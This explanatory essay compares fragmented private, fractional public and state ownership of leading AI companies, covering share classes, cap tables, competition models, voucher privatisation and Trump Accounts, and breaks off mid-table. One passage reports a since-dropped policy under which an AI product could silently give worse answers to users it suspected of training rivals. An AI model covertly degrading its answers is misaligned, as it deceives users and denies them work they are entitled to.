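# Who should own AI companies: shared public ownership, divided private ownership, state ownership and the risk of capture

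## Ownership, control and the companies in question

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. All of them have private shareholders. If AI comes to do much of the work that people now do for wages, some of the income that used to go to workers will go to those shareholders instead. Whoever controls the companies also decides which systems they build, whom they sell to and what risks they take.

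Nobody knows how large that income will be. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, found no evidence of widespread job disruption from AI as of July 2026. Investors are still betting that the income will be large. The briefing reports that projected AI investment for 2026 exceeds $1 trillion worldwide, and that eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up over 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

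Some proposals for who should own AI companies would leave them in private hands and rely on there being many owners, some would give them to the state, and some would give the public part ownership. Comparing these proposals requires a few terms from company law.

### What a share is

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, so someone who holds ten shares out of a hundred owns a tenth of it. A share can carry two kinds of legal rights, and an ordinary share carries both. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to dividends (payments out of profit), money from buybacks (the company's purchases of its own shares) and the proceeds of a sale. Control rights let the holder vote, appoint directors or block decisions.

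A company can separate ownership from control by issuing several classes of share, and Anthropic has done so about as completely as a company can. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry a full claim on profits but no vote on general matters. The public buys Class A shares, which carry a claim on profits and share the remaining 49.9% of the vote. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Class N shares turn into Class A when their holder sells them, so the buyer gets a vote that the seller did not have, but the founders keep their majority.

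Cash-flow rights do not guarantee shareholders any payment. Shareholders are paid after staff, suppliers, lenders and the tax authorities, and they cannot demand a dividend, because the company's board decides whether to pay one. A fast-growing company usually spends the money on growth instead. It may also have no profit to distribute. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025, according to a figure from the writer Ed Zitron that Rogelberg (2026) cites in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*. An AI company's owners may therefore go years with only a rising share price, which they can turn into money by selling their shares. Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on its private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly on Anthropic stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Those gains reflect a higher valuation of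 the shares, not payments from Anthropic.

Amazon and Google are suppliers to Anthropic as well as shareholders, so they could do well out of the company even if it never paid a dividend. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Both companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services. A public fund that held the same shares without these contracts could not do well unless Anthropic paid a dividend.

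### Boards, duties and dilution

Shareholders do not run the company themselves. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The rules for electing directors can matter more than the number of shares anyone holds. Anthropic's general shareholder vote fills only three of its seven board seats, so the founders' share settles those three, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. (The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on the reading of the company's filing in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.)

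Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and in the interest of the company and its shareholders rather than their own. A director who steered a large chip order to a supplier she secretly owned would breach it. The duty is the same whoever appoints the director, so a government appointee owes it to the company and all its shareholders, not to the government or its voters.

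OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with more than a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, not the people the purpose is meant to help. Even a small stake might therefore give a public fund the right to sue, as well as dividends.

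Ownership percentages also move. When a company issues new shares to raise money, everyone who does not buy any ends up with a smaller part of the whole, which is dilution. If investors value a company at *V* before they put in new money *I*, a holder's old percentage *p* becomes

*p* × *V* / (*V* + *I*).

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the money came in. A holder with 26% who bought none of the new shares would fall to 26 × 730/840, or about 22.6%. The stake would be worth about $190 billion both before and after the sale, but the holder would have a smaller share of the votes, if the shares carry them. A public fund that could not afford to buy into each new round would lose influence in the same way, even if its shares rose in value.

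### The three arrangements

Fragmented private ownership is private ownership split among many competing companies, many small shareholders, or both. Under state ownership, the government owns a company outright or holds enough of it to direct it. Fractional public ownership means a public body holds some of a company's shares and private investors hold the rest. The public body is often a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for a public purpose.

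| Arrangement | Who receives the profit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented private ownership | Private shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Directors whom private shareholders elect |
| Fractional public ownership | The public body for its part, private shareholders for the rest | Usually the private holders, unless the public's shares have votes or board seats |
| State ownership | The government, along with any remaining private holders | Ministers, or the managers they appoint |

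These are pure types, and share classes can make the right-hand column inaccurate. A government could hold 30% of a company in non-voting shares and decide nothing, or hold one special share and be able to stop a merger. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese state investments in AI firms often give the government certain decision-making rights. Even a partial stake can therefore bring some of the control that people associate with state ownership. Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund, which the government launched in 2026 to invest in start-ups, is a much milder form of state involvement. The line between fractional and state ownership is hardest to draw near the middle. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put half of the equity of certain AI companies, with votes and board seats, into a public fund. Whether that counts as fractional or state ownership depends on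 how the government would use the votes.

The first row also needs careful reading, because a few people can control a company that has thousands of shareholders. Anthropic's profits belong to a wide group of investors, but seven people hold most of the general vote.

### Who owns the leading companies now

**Anthropic** has the best-documented ownership of the newer companies because it has just sold shares to the public. It began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg reports, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the offering, all in non-voting shares. Amazon still holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%.

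Alongside the listing, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale. The buyers were Microsoft, Google and five chip and memory makers: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC. Most of the seven also supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the private sale and the public offering together. Zinner points out that trading since then moves money between investors and brings the company nothing. A public fund that bought existing shares on the exchange would therefore pay their present owners, whereas one that bought new shares would finance the company.

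**OpenAI**'s ownership is harder to establish. It began as a nonprofit and finished restructuring in October 2025, when the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. Staff and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. The foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors, while Microsoft cannot, despite having slightly more of the stock. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. Even that report, from December 2026, relies on the October 2025 percentage.

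The percentages must have moved since, because the February funding round grew to $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion. A table that has circulated since April purports to show OpenAI's shareholdings after the round. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* lists the main entries as Microsoft 26.79%, the foundation 25.8%, SoftBank (a Japanese investment group) 11.66%, Amazon 4.66% and Nvidia 3.47%, with current and former employees at roughly 20%. The newsletter The VC Corner notes that the document is labelled as estimated or reconstructed and "not an official disclosure".

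There are good reasons to distrust the leaked table. A $122 billion round should have cut the foundation's stake to about 22% and Microsoft's to about 23%, yet the table shows both almost unchanged since October 2025. Microsoft did take part in the round, but to stay at 26.79% it would have needed about $31 billion of new shares, roughly as many as Nvidia bought. Another version, on the anonymous website *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), gives Nvidia 3.52% and Amazon 5.88%. Dividing $30 billion and $50 billion by $852 billion gives almost exactly those figures, so somebody may have worked them out from press reports. The trade site Verdict also reports that Amazon paid in only $15 billion of its $50 billion at the start, and that the other $35 billion depended on future conditions. If we leave out that $35 billion and assume that neither the foundation nor Microsoft bought new shares, the formula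 above gives rough estimates of 23% for the foundation and 24% for Microsoft, which are a better guide than the leaked table.

OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and it has since moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It cut both figures after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

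SpaceX took over **xAI** in February 2026 and listed in June, and within about a week the stock market valued the combined company at more than $2.5 trillion, as Rogelberg reports. Musk is its largest shareholder. xAI no longer has its own shareholders, so anyone who wants a share of its profits has to buy into rockets and satellites as well. A law that took a stake in "AI companies" would have to settle how to treat a company that also has other businesses.

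**Google** poses the same difficulty on a larger scale, since its AI work is part of a business that earns most of its money from advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, has been on the stock market since 2004 and has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no vote per share. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares, so they have long held a majority of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the stock. Alphabet's shareholders also indirectly own Google's stake in Anthropic.

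Foreign governments already own parts of these companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, took part in OpenAI's 2026 funding round. The only figure for its stake, 0.69%, comes from the same anonymous website and deserves no more trust than the rest. Anthropic (2025) named GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, among the significant investors in its September 2025 round, but did not give the size of its holding. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX had both invested in xAI before SpaceX took it over, and Norway's fund holds shares in Alphabet, as it does in most large listed companies. Leading AI companies are therefore already partly in public ownership, though mostly by the publics of countries other than the one that regulates them.

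### The political question in 2026

Ownership became a political question in the United States as these companies prepared to sell shares to the public, which put a price on wealth that had been hard to see. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Sanders announced his bill on 2 June. On 5 June, President Donald Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

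## Private ownership divided among many companies or many shareholders

Leaving AI companies in private hands and trying to give them many owners is simpler than any of these proposals. This can mean having many companies, which compete until prices fall, or many shareholders, who each receive part of the profit. The two aims conflict because competition reduces the profits available to shareholders.

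### Many companies

Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, published the standard model of competition among a few companies in 1838. They all sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price falls until customers buy everything. Suppose that the price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the companies' total output, and that each unit costs *c* to make. A company that produces *q* then earns

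(*a* − *bQ* − *c*) × *q*.

A company stops expanding when one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when *a* − *bQ* − *c* = *bq*. With *N* identical companies, *Q* equals *Nq*, so each produces (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*N* + 1)). Customers' gain is the most they would have paid for what they bought, minus what they did pay. In units of (*a* − *c*)²/*b*, the companies' total profit is *N*/(*N* + 1)² and their customers' gain is *N*²/(2(*N* + 1)²).

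| Companies | Price | Owners' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 4 | $3.60 | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| 10 | $2.73 | 0.083 | 0.413 | 0.496 |

The prices are for a product that costs $2 to make and for which nobody would pay more than $10. A monopoly's owners get two-thirds of the total gain. With ten companies, the owners get a sixth of a somewhat larger total, and customers get the rest. Going from one company to four helps customers about twice as much as going from four to ten.

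Real AI companies differ in size and sell different products, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Who the customers are matters more, because they gain according to how much they buy and how much they would have been willing to pay. A bank that ran its back office on Claude would gain far more than a pensioner who asked it for recipes, and the bank's savings would reach its own customers only if banks also competed hard. Someone who owns no shares and buys little AI gains little as either an owner or a customer. If she has also lost her job to AI, she may be worse off however many companies there are.

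A country can gain companies when new ones enter the market or when a court breaks up an existing one under antitrust law. A break-up does not change who the owners are. When the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, the shareholders received shares in each successor company. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, then owned about a quarter of each successor. Common ownership, in which one investor holds shares in several competing companies, may also give those companies less reason to undercut each other.

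Breaking up an AI company would be unusual because a court could give every successor a copy of the same trained model, whereas a physical asset such as a refinery can go to only one of them. The successors would start with the same model, but each would then have to pay for training its next model by itself.

That cost is the main obstacle to having many companies. Training a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars in total, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, and computing power on the necessary scale is increasingly scarce. Suppose each company in Cournot's model must spend 0.04, in the table's units, before it can sell anything. Four companies would each earn 0.04 from sales and break even, so a fifth would stay out. Ten would each earn 0.008 and lose money until most of them closed or merged.

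The companies also duplicate some of each other's training. After subtracting the cost of training, the total gain is largest with two companies, at 0.364, compared with 0.320 for four. Customers would still prefer four, because their own gain would be 0.320 instead of 0.222. The training cost of 0.04 per company is only an illustration, but any large fixed cost creates the same problem. A government that wanted ten leading AI companies would probably have to subsidise several of them or make the leaders share their models.

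### Racing and concentration

More competition could also make AI more dangerous. Suppose a company wants to hold back a new model for three months of safety tests, and each rival independently has a 10% chance of overtaking it in that time. The company's chance of losing its lead is 10% with one rival, 27% with three and 61% with nine. The more rivals it has, the more tempting it becomes to cut the tests short.

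The argument that competition makes companies rush depends on how close the rivals are. A rival two years behind puts little pressure on the leader. Ten companies with a tenth of the chips each might each move more slowly than one company with all of them. A safety rule that bound every company, including foreign ones, would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting.

Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that centralising access to it can therefore seem reasonable. He objects that a handful of private companies then decide who can work on the most capable systems and what research they can do. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after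 criticism, but Konwinski complains that the company thought it was entitled to make that decision. He also argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many researchers to have access to the technology.

The two arguments are compatible, because a company with no close rival can wait for its safety tests but also has nobody to correct it if it decides badly. Konwinski proposes a research commons with its own computing power, paid for with public and philanthropic money, and concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons might find mistakes that those companies had missed, but it would do little to lower their prices or profits, so it would leave the distribution of income roughly unchanged.

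### Many shareholders

Dividing the shares of each company among more people spreads the profit but does not change prices. It also leaves small shareholders with almost no reason to watch over the company. Suppose an investor could spend $100,000 on lawyers and analysts to prevent a mistake that would cost Anthropic $100 million. With the company valued at $1.5 trillion, someone who owned $10,000 of its stock would save 67 cents. Even an investor with $1 billion of stock would save only about $67,000, less than the $100,000 spent. Each shareholder does better if somebody else pays, so often nobody does, and the managers decide. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership from control in large American companies in 1932.

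In an ordinary listed company, an investor who thinks the managers are doing badly can buy enough shares to replace them. Nobody can do that at Anthropic or Alphabet, because the founders hold most of the general shareholder vote. Spreading the other shares more widely would change who receives the profit, but not who controls the companies.

Many Americans own shares, but most of the value also belongs to a small group. About 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, counting retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. In 2025, the richest tenth of households held about 87% of the value of shares and mutual funds, the richest 1% held half, and the poorer half held only about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's wealth accounts. These figures leave out workplace pension plans, which are spread somewhat more evenly. If AI companies paid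 money to American households in those proportions, an average household in the top 1% would receive roughly 2,500 times as much as an average household in the poorer half. Giving shares to employees would help only the people who already work for these companies. To reach everyone else, a government would have to hand out the shares itself.

### Voucher privatisation

Czechoslovakia and Russia did this in the early 1990s, on a scale that no country has matched since. Both had thousands of state companies to privatize and citizens with too little money to buy them, so their governments gave people vouchers that they could exchange for shares. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who had worked on the Russian programme, argued for the method in *Voucher privatization*. They granted that politics had largely dictated its design, but argued that a programme politicians would accept could also make companies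 more efficient.

In Czechoslovakia, an adult could buy a book of 1,000 voucher points for about a week's average wage and bid the points for shares in companies over several rounds. The government raised the price in points wherever demand was too high. About 8.5 million people took part in the first wave. Few of them knew anything about the companies, and most handed their points to investment funds, which bid the points and gave them shares in the fund in return. *Investment Privatization* (2002) describes this pooling in both countries.

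Anyone could start such a fund. Viktor Kožený, then in his late twenties, founded one of the largest groups, Harvard Capital and Consulting. His advertisements promised people ten times what they had paid for their vouchers, and hundreds of thousands signed up. In 2010 a Czech court convicted him of fraud over the handling of the group's assets and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Russia issued nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, for a small fee. The holder could bid it for shares at an auction, put it into a fund or sell it for cash on the street. At most companies, workers and managers had taken an option to buy 51% of the shares cheaply before the auction, so the public and the funds could bid only for a minority.

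A few hundred funds were supposed to supervise company managers because millions of small shareholders could not. Ellerman's *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds*, written at the World Bank in the late 1990s, explains why the funds had little reason to do so. Suppose a fund owns 30% of a company, and the firm managing the fund charges a yearly fee of 3% of the fund's value. If the management firm works hard and makes the company worth $100 more, its yearly fee rises by $100 × 0.30 × 0.03, or 90 cents. If the gain lasts ten years, the firm earns an extra $9 in total.

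The manager could make much more by stealing. If he got the company to overpay a supplier he owned by $100, the company would be worth $100 less and his fee would fall by the same 90 cents, but he would keep the $100. Czechs called this tunnelling. Ellerman lists side contracts of this kind along with fees for sitting on dozens of boards. The citizens who owned the funds could not stop it, because they were as scattered as the shareholders whom the funds were meant to replace, and in practice the management firms governed the funds.

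Ellerman says that his argument is institutional and not statistical, so it needs support from people who measured what happened, and it gets a good deal:

- *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, a World Bank study of both countries, found that the funds had either failed to raise the value of their holdings or failed to share the gains with their investors. Dividends were extremely low.
- Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 Russian funds, which made up 69% of the sector by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. The funds had relatively little influence on how those companies were run, because insiders dominated them.
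- Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001), in *Ownership Structure and the Temptation to Loot*, used new data on privatised Czech companies. They found that owners had stripped assets, and also that larger companies had borrowed heavily with no intention of repaying and used the loans for private purposes.

Dispersed ownership was not solely to blame, because the Czech loans came from banks that the state still controlled and that had little incentive to make borrowers repay. Cull and colleagues conclude that financial incentives and regulation matter as much as who owns the shares. *Investment Privatization* also gives a more favorable account of the funds that banks ran, finding that they had a positive influence on the companies in their portfolios, partly because the banks had capital to offer when hardly anyone else did.

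Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, trace the Russian failures to the government's initial allocation of shares, which favoured insiders, and to company boundaries that made no commercial sense. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid mass privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they came to think that it leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has the institutions to control it.

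The United States has far better versions of those institutions than Russia had in 1992, including audited accounts, courts that hear shareholders' suits and a stock market where anyone can sell in seconds. Large-scale tunnelling out of a listed AI company is therefore unlikely. Some shareholders can still earn money from a company in ways others cannot, as Amazon and Google do through their supply contracts with Anthropic. Those contracts are public and there is no sign of abuse, but a citizen with one share has no practical way to check whether the price is fair.

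### Share accounts for children

The nearest American equivalent of the voucher is the Trump Account, an investment account for children. Congress created the accounts in 2025, and they opened on 4 July 2026. They are a limited form of universal basic capital, a policy that gives everyone a share of capital or of the income from it. The government pays $1,000 into the account of each US citizen born from 2025 to 2028, according to a notice from the IRS, the US tax authority. Families, employers and donors can add more.

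By October the Treasury had automatically opened about 70 million accounts, but parents have to claim an account before the child can benefit from contributions, according to *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children* (Cirrone, 2026). The programme held more than $9 billion by December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That averages about $130 an account, but balances vary widely because most children are too old for the $1,000 and relatives have put in over $1 billion, which presumably went mainly to children whose families had money to spare.

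The accounts avoid the worst faults of the voucher funds. The money goes into funds that track a broad index of American shares. Their fees are capped at 0.1% a year, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of Notice 2025-68* (2025), or $1 on a balance of $1,000, compared with $30 at a 3% fee. Because the funds have to copy an index, their managers also have little room to favour a friend's company. But the accounts do not reduce the monitoring problem, because no child or parent will study Anthropic's financial statements to protect a few dollars, and the fund's manager, not the child, votes the shares.

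In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting shares in AI companies into these accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to people familiar with the talks (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). The advisers had made no decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also named the accounts as a possible vehicle, Quartz (2026) reports.

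The children already own AI shares to some extent. Of every $1,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, more than $400 goes into the eight big technology companies with large AI businesses. An account could not buy a fund made up only of AI companies, because the law excludes any index that covers a single industry or sector, as the Treasury Department and IRS note in their proposed investment rules. Donors can also give shares to the accounts, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) limits such gifts to stock that trades readily on a public market. Anthropic's Class A shares now meet that condition, but OpenAI's will not until it lists.

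Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". Whether and when a child got anything from such shares would therefore depend on the rules for selling them.

### When the holder may sell

Elon Musk has made those rules matter in practice. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that in October he promised every child in America a SpaceX share, and that by the end of November he and the company were together offering two shares to every active account. Because SpaceX owns xAI, the accounts are about to receive shares in an AI company whatever Bessent and Lutnick decide. Children whose parents have not claimed their accounts will probably miss out.

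The gift would transfer very little control. In July, Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, pledged shares in the company to about 2 million children, and each share carries one vote, according to Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*. Two of these shares in each of 70 million accounts would carry 140 million votes. Musk held about 6.42 billion shares in June, so he would outvote all the children together by about 45 to 1 even if each of his shares carried only one vote.

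Families cannot choose or reject donated shares, as PBS News' *Trump Accounts expand to millions of children, but new rules raise questions* (2026) explains, and they must keep the shares for years. Voucher holders were much freer to sell.

| What the person holds | When they can sell | When they can take the money out |
|---|---|---|
| Russian voucher | At once | At once |
| Czech shares bought with points | Once the shares arrived | On sale |
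| Index fund in a Trump Account | Any time, to buy another approved fund | After the year the child turns 17 |
| Donated shares in a Trump Account | After five years, or after the year the child turns 17 if that comes sooner | After the year the child turns 17 |

A ban on early sale has some merit. Many Russians sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash and did not know what the vouchers were worth, and people with money and better information bought them. A programme meant to keep ownership spread out needs some way to prevent this.

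But the ban also takes away the one protection a small shareholder normally has, which is the ability to sell. SpaceX stock fell from $165 in early July to about $146 in mid-October. A child who already held it could not have sold, and *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) reports that even a deteriorating balance sheet would not justify an exception under the rules. If the trustee who runs the account sells too soon, they have to buy back the same number of shares. Two SpaceX shares at the October price are worth $292, which is nearly a quarter of an account that also holds the government's $1,000, and all of an account that holds nothing else. When the idea of donated stock first surfaced in May, Roll (2026) described readers' alarm that one child might receive the next Nvidia and another a future Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

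Donors, however, benefit from the ban because it stops millions of families from selling at once and pushing down the price of the shares that donors have kept. The Treasury explains the ban by saying that donors hope families will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". Tens of millions of households with such a stake might also be slow to support a regulation or tax that would lower SpaceX's share price. The rule may not survive in its present form, because it is temporary and at least one tax specialist quoted by Almazora sees room for a court challenge.

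Most of the arguments for a lock-up only justify preventing early withdrawal. An account could let families swap a donated share for a broad index fund on the first day but keep the money inside until the child grew up. That would prevent the sales at low prices that happened in Russia without tying a child's savings to one company.

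## Ownership and control by the state

Shares in a child's account carry almost no control over a company. A government that wants to decide how AI companies behave, as well as who receives their profits, could own them itself. It could nationalise an existing company, buy enough shares to direct one, or build its own laboratory.

### Taking over, buying in or building

Nationalisation means the state takes over a whole company. Supporters of nationalising AI companies usually argue that the technology is too dangerous to leave with a few rich owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. He objects to a draft bill that Anthropic supports, under which, he says, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Congress could address that objection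 by making the bill's threshold stricter, without nationalising any company.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At recent valuations, buying Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $2.35 trillion. If the government borrowed that at 4%, it would owe $94 billion a year in interest, and OpenAI, at least, has no profit to pay it with. The present owners would lose no money, because they would receive the full value of their shares in cash.

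A controlling stake is cheaper and need not be a majority. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. According to the free-market think tank R Street, that was enough to defeat the board's proposal to keep one vote per share, with the help of a French law that gives long-term shareholders double votes. Part-ownership is attractive because private co-owners remain and can object to waste, and the share price still reflects what investors think of the management.

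The United States has moved some way toward state ownership, taking stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026). States usually either hold a majority and run the company or hold a minority and stay passive. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* argues that the Trump administration instead buys small stakes, such as 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but still presses companies over where they invest.

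If the government built its own laboratory, it would not have to buy out the owners of existing companies, and users would gain an alternative to those companies. But matching private spending would be difficult. Private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, according to an analysis cited by Lawfare. A public laboratory could do useful work on a small budget, but it could not train a model that rivals the best.

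### What a contract cannot specify

Who owns an AI company matters mainly because a government cannot write everything it wants from the company into a contract or a law. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from this problem and uses a prison as its main example. A contract can fix the number of beds, but nobody can list in advance every way a manager might save money on guards. Whoever has the control rights decides what the contract leaves open. The paper treats regulation as another incomplete contract, so its argument also covers a private laboratory that the state regulates.

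In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into finding savings worth *c*(*e*), which reduce quality by *b*(*e*), and effort *i* into ideas that raise quality by *β*(*i*) after costs. Society gains most when the manager maximises

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A private manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage to quality. To be paid for an improvement he has to bargain with the government, and they split the gain equally, so he maximises

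*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A manager on the state's payroll needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace him and still use part of his idea. If *λ* is the fraction of an idea's value that depends on keeping him, he gets half of that fraction and maximises

(*λ*/2) × [*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*.

The private manager therefore cuts costs too much, while the public manager puts too little effort into both savings and improvements. For example, let *c*(*e*) be 4√*e*, *β*(*i*) be 4√*i* and *λ* be one half, and suppose each dollar saved destroys a fixed amount of quality.

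| Quality lost per dollar saved | Society's gain, private owner | Society's gain, state owner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 6.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 50 cents | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 90 cents | −0.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

With these numbers, private ownership is better as long as each dollar saved costs less than about 63 cents in lost quality. Other functions would give a different threshold, but the trade-off between cost and quality would remain.

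Cost-cutting at AI companies probably threatens safety more than any other aspect of quality. A laboratory that halves its testing saves money at once, but if its model then helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. When the product is bad code, the customer notices and goes elsewhere. Hart and colleagues find that private supply works best where sellers compete and buyers can judge what they get. Their theory therefore gives little reason for the state to own a company that sells coding help, and more reason for it to control how that company tests dangerous models.

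Even so, a government might not need to own an AI company to control its testing. *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998) argues that governments can pursue many social goals through contracts and regulation. A law that requires a particular test leaves the company less room to skimp on testing. It is unclear whether lawmakers can keep such rules up to date when new models appear every few months.

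Hart and colleagues first assume a government that wants what is good for the public, then drop that assumption. An official who takes bribes will privatise too much, because a private owner will pay a larger bribe for the asset than a manager will for an insecure job. If officials instead use jobs to reward supporters, they will keep too much in state hands.

### Losses, jobs and votes

In the 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai identified another weakness of state companies, which he called the soft budget constraint. A company has a soft budget constraint if it expects somebody, usually the state, to cover its losses, and a hard one if it must close when it runs out of money.

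Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 billion on a training run that has a 30% chance of bringing in $20 billion. On average the run loses $4 billion, so a company spending its own money should refuse. If the treasury covers losses, the laboratory gains $10 billion when the run succeeds and loses nothing when it fails, so the same run is worth $3 billion on average to its managers.

Kornai (2014) argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that the idea applies beyond loss-making socialist companies. A private AI company could expect a rescue too if its collapse would drag down the stock market or the banks. State ownership strengthens this expectation, because ministers would have to close their own company.

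Politicians may also want a state company to lose money. Shleifer and Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* observes that officials and voters often know that a state company is inefficient. It cites overstaffed national airlines, a steel plant near Naples that hired people but never made steel, and American municipal services that employed 20% to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output. The extra workers and their unions repay the politician with votes.

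Their model shows why it matters how control rights and cash-flow rights are combined. Suppose a minister makes an AI company keep 1,000 people it does not need, at $200,000 each. If the state owns the whole company, the treasury loses $200 million a year, and the finance ministry will probably object. If the state owns 10% and the minister can still give the order, the treasury loses $20 million and private shareholders lose the other $180 million. Favours become cheap for a politician who has control but few of the cash-flow rights. Shleifer and Vishny accordingly find that selling off the profits while politicians keep control makes a company less efficient, whereas giving managers control usually makes it more so. (Unlimited bribery would cancel the difference, because managers and politicians could simply buy decisions from each other.)

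The Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The share gives the government a veto but no large claim on profits.

AI laboratories employ few people relative to their value, so hiring unneeded staff would win few votes. A minister would gain more by putting a data centre in a marginal district, or by holding back a product that threatened the jobs of a well-organised profession. Some voters would welcome holding back the product, and it might even be good policy, but the minister would be doing one profession a favour rather than applying a general rule.

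### What happened when states owned companies

Economists have compared state and private companies many times. A World Bank review, *Public versus Private Ownership*, found the theory more ambiguous than the evidence, which mostly favours private owners. Megginson and Netter (2001), in *From State to Market*, bring together much of that evidence, including these studies:

| Companies compared | Result |
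|---|---|
| 500 largest companies outside the US, 1983 | Private companies were more profitable and productive; part-state companies were no more profitable than wholly state-owned ones |
| 23 international airlines, 1973–83 | Full private ownership added 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth |
| Indian companies, 1973–89 | Average efficiency score of 0.975 for private, 0.912 for part-state and 0.638 for state companies |
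| 61 companies in 18 countries, three years before and after sale | Sales, efficiency, profits and investment rose; no sign that employment fell |
| 218 Mexican companies sold by June 1992 | Output rose 54.3% and employment fell by half |
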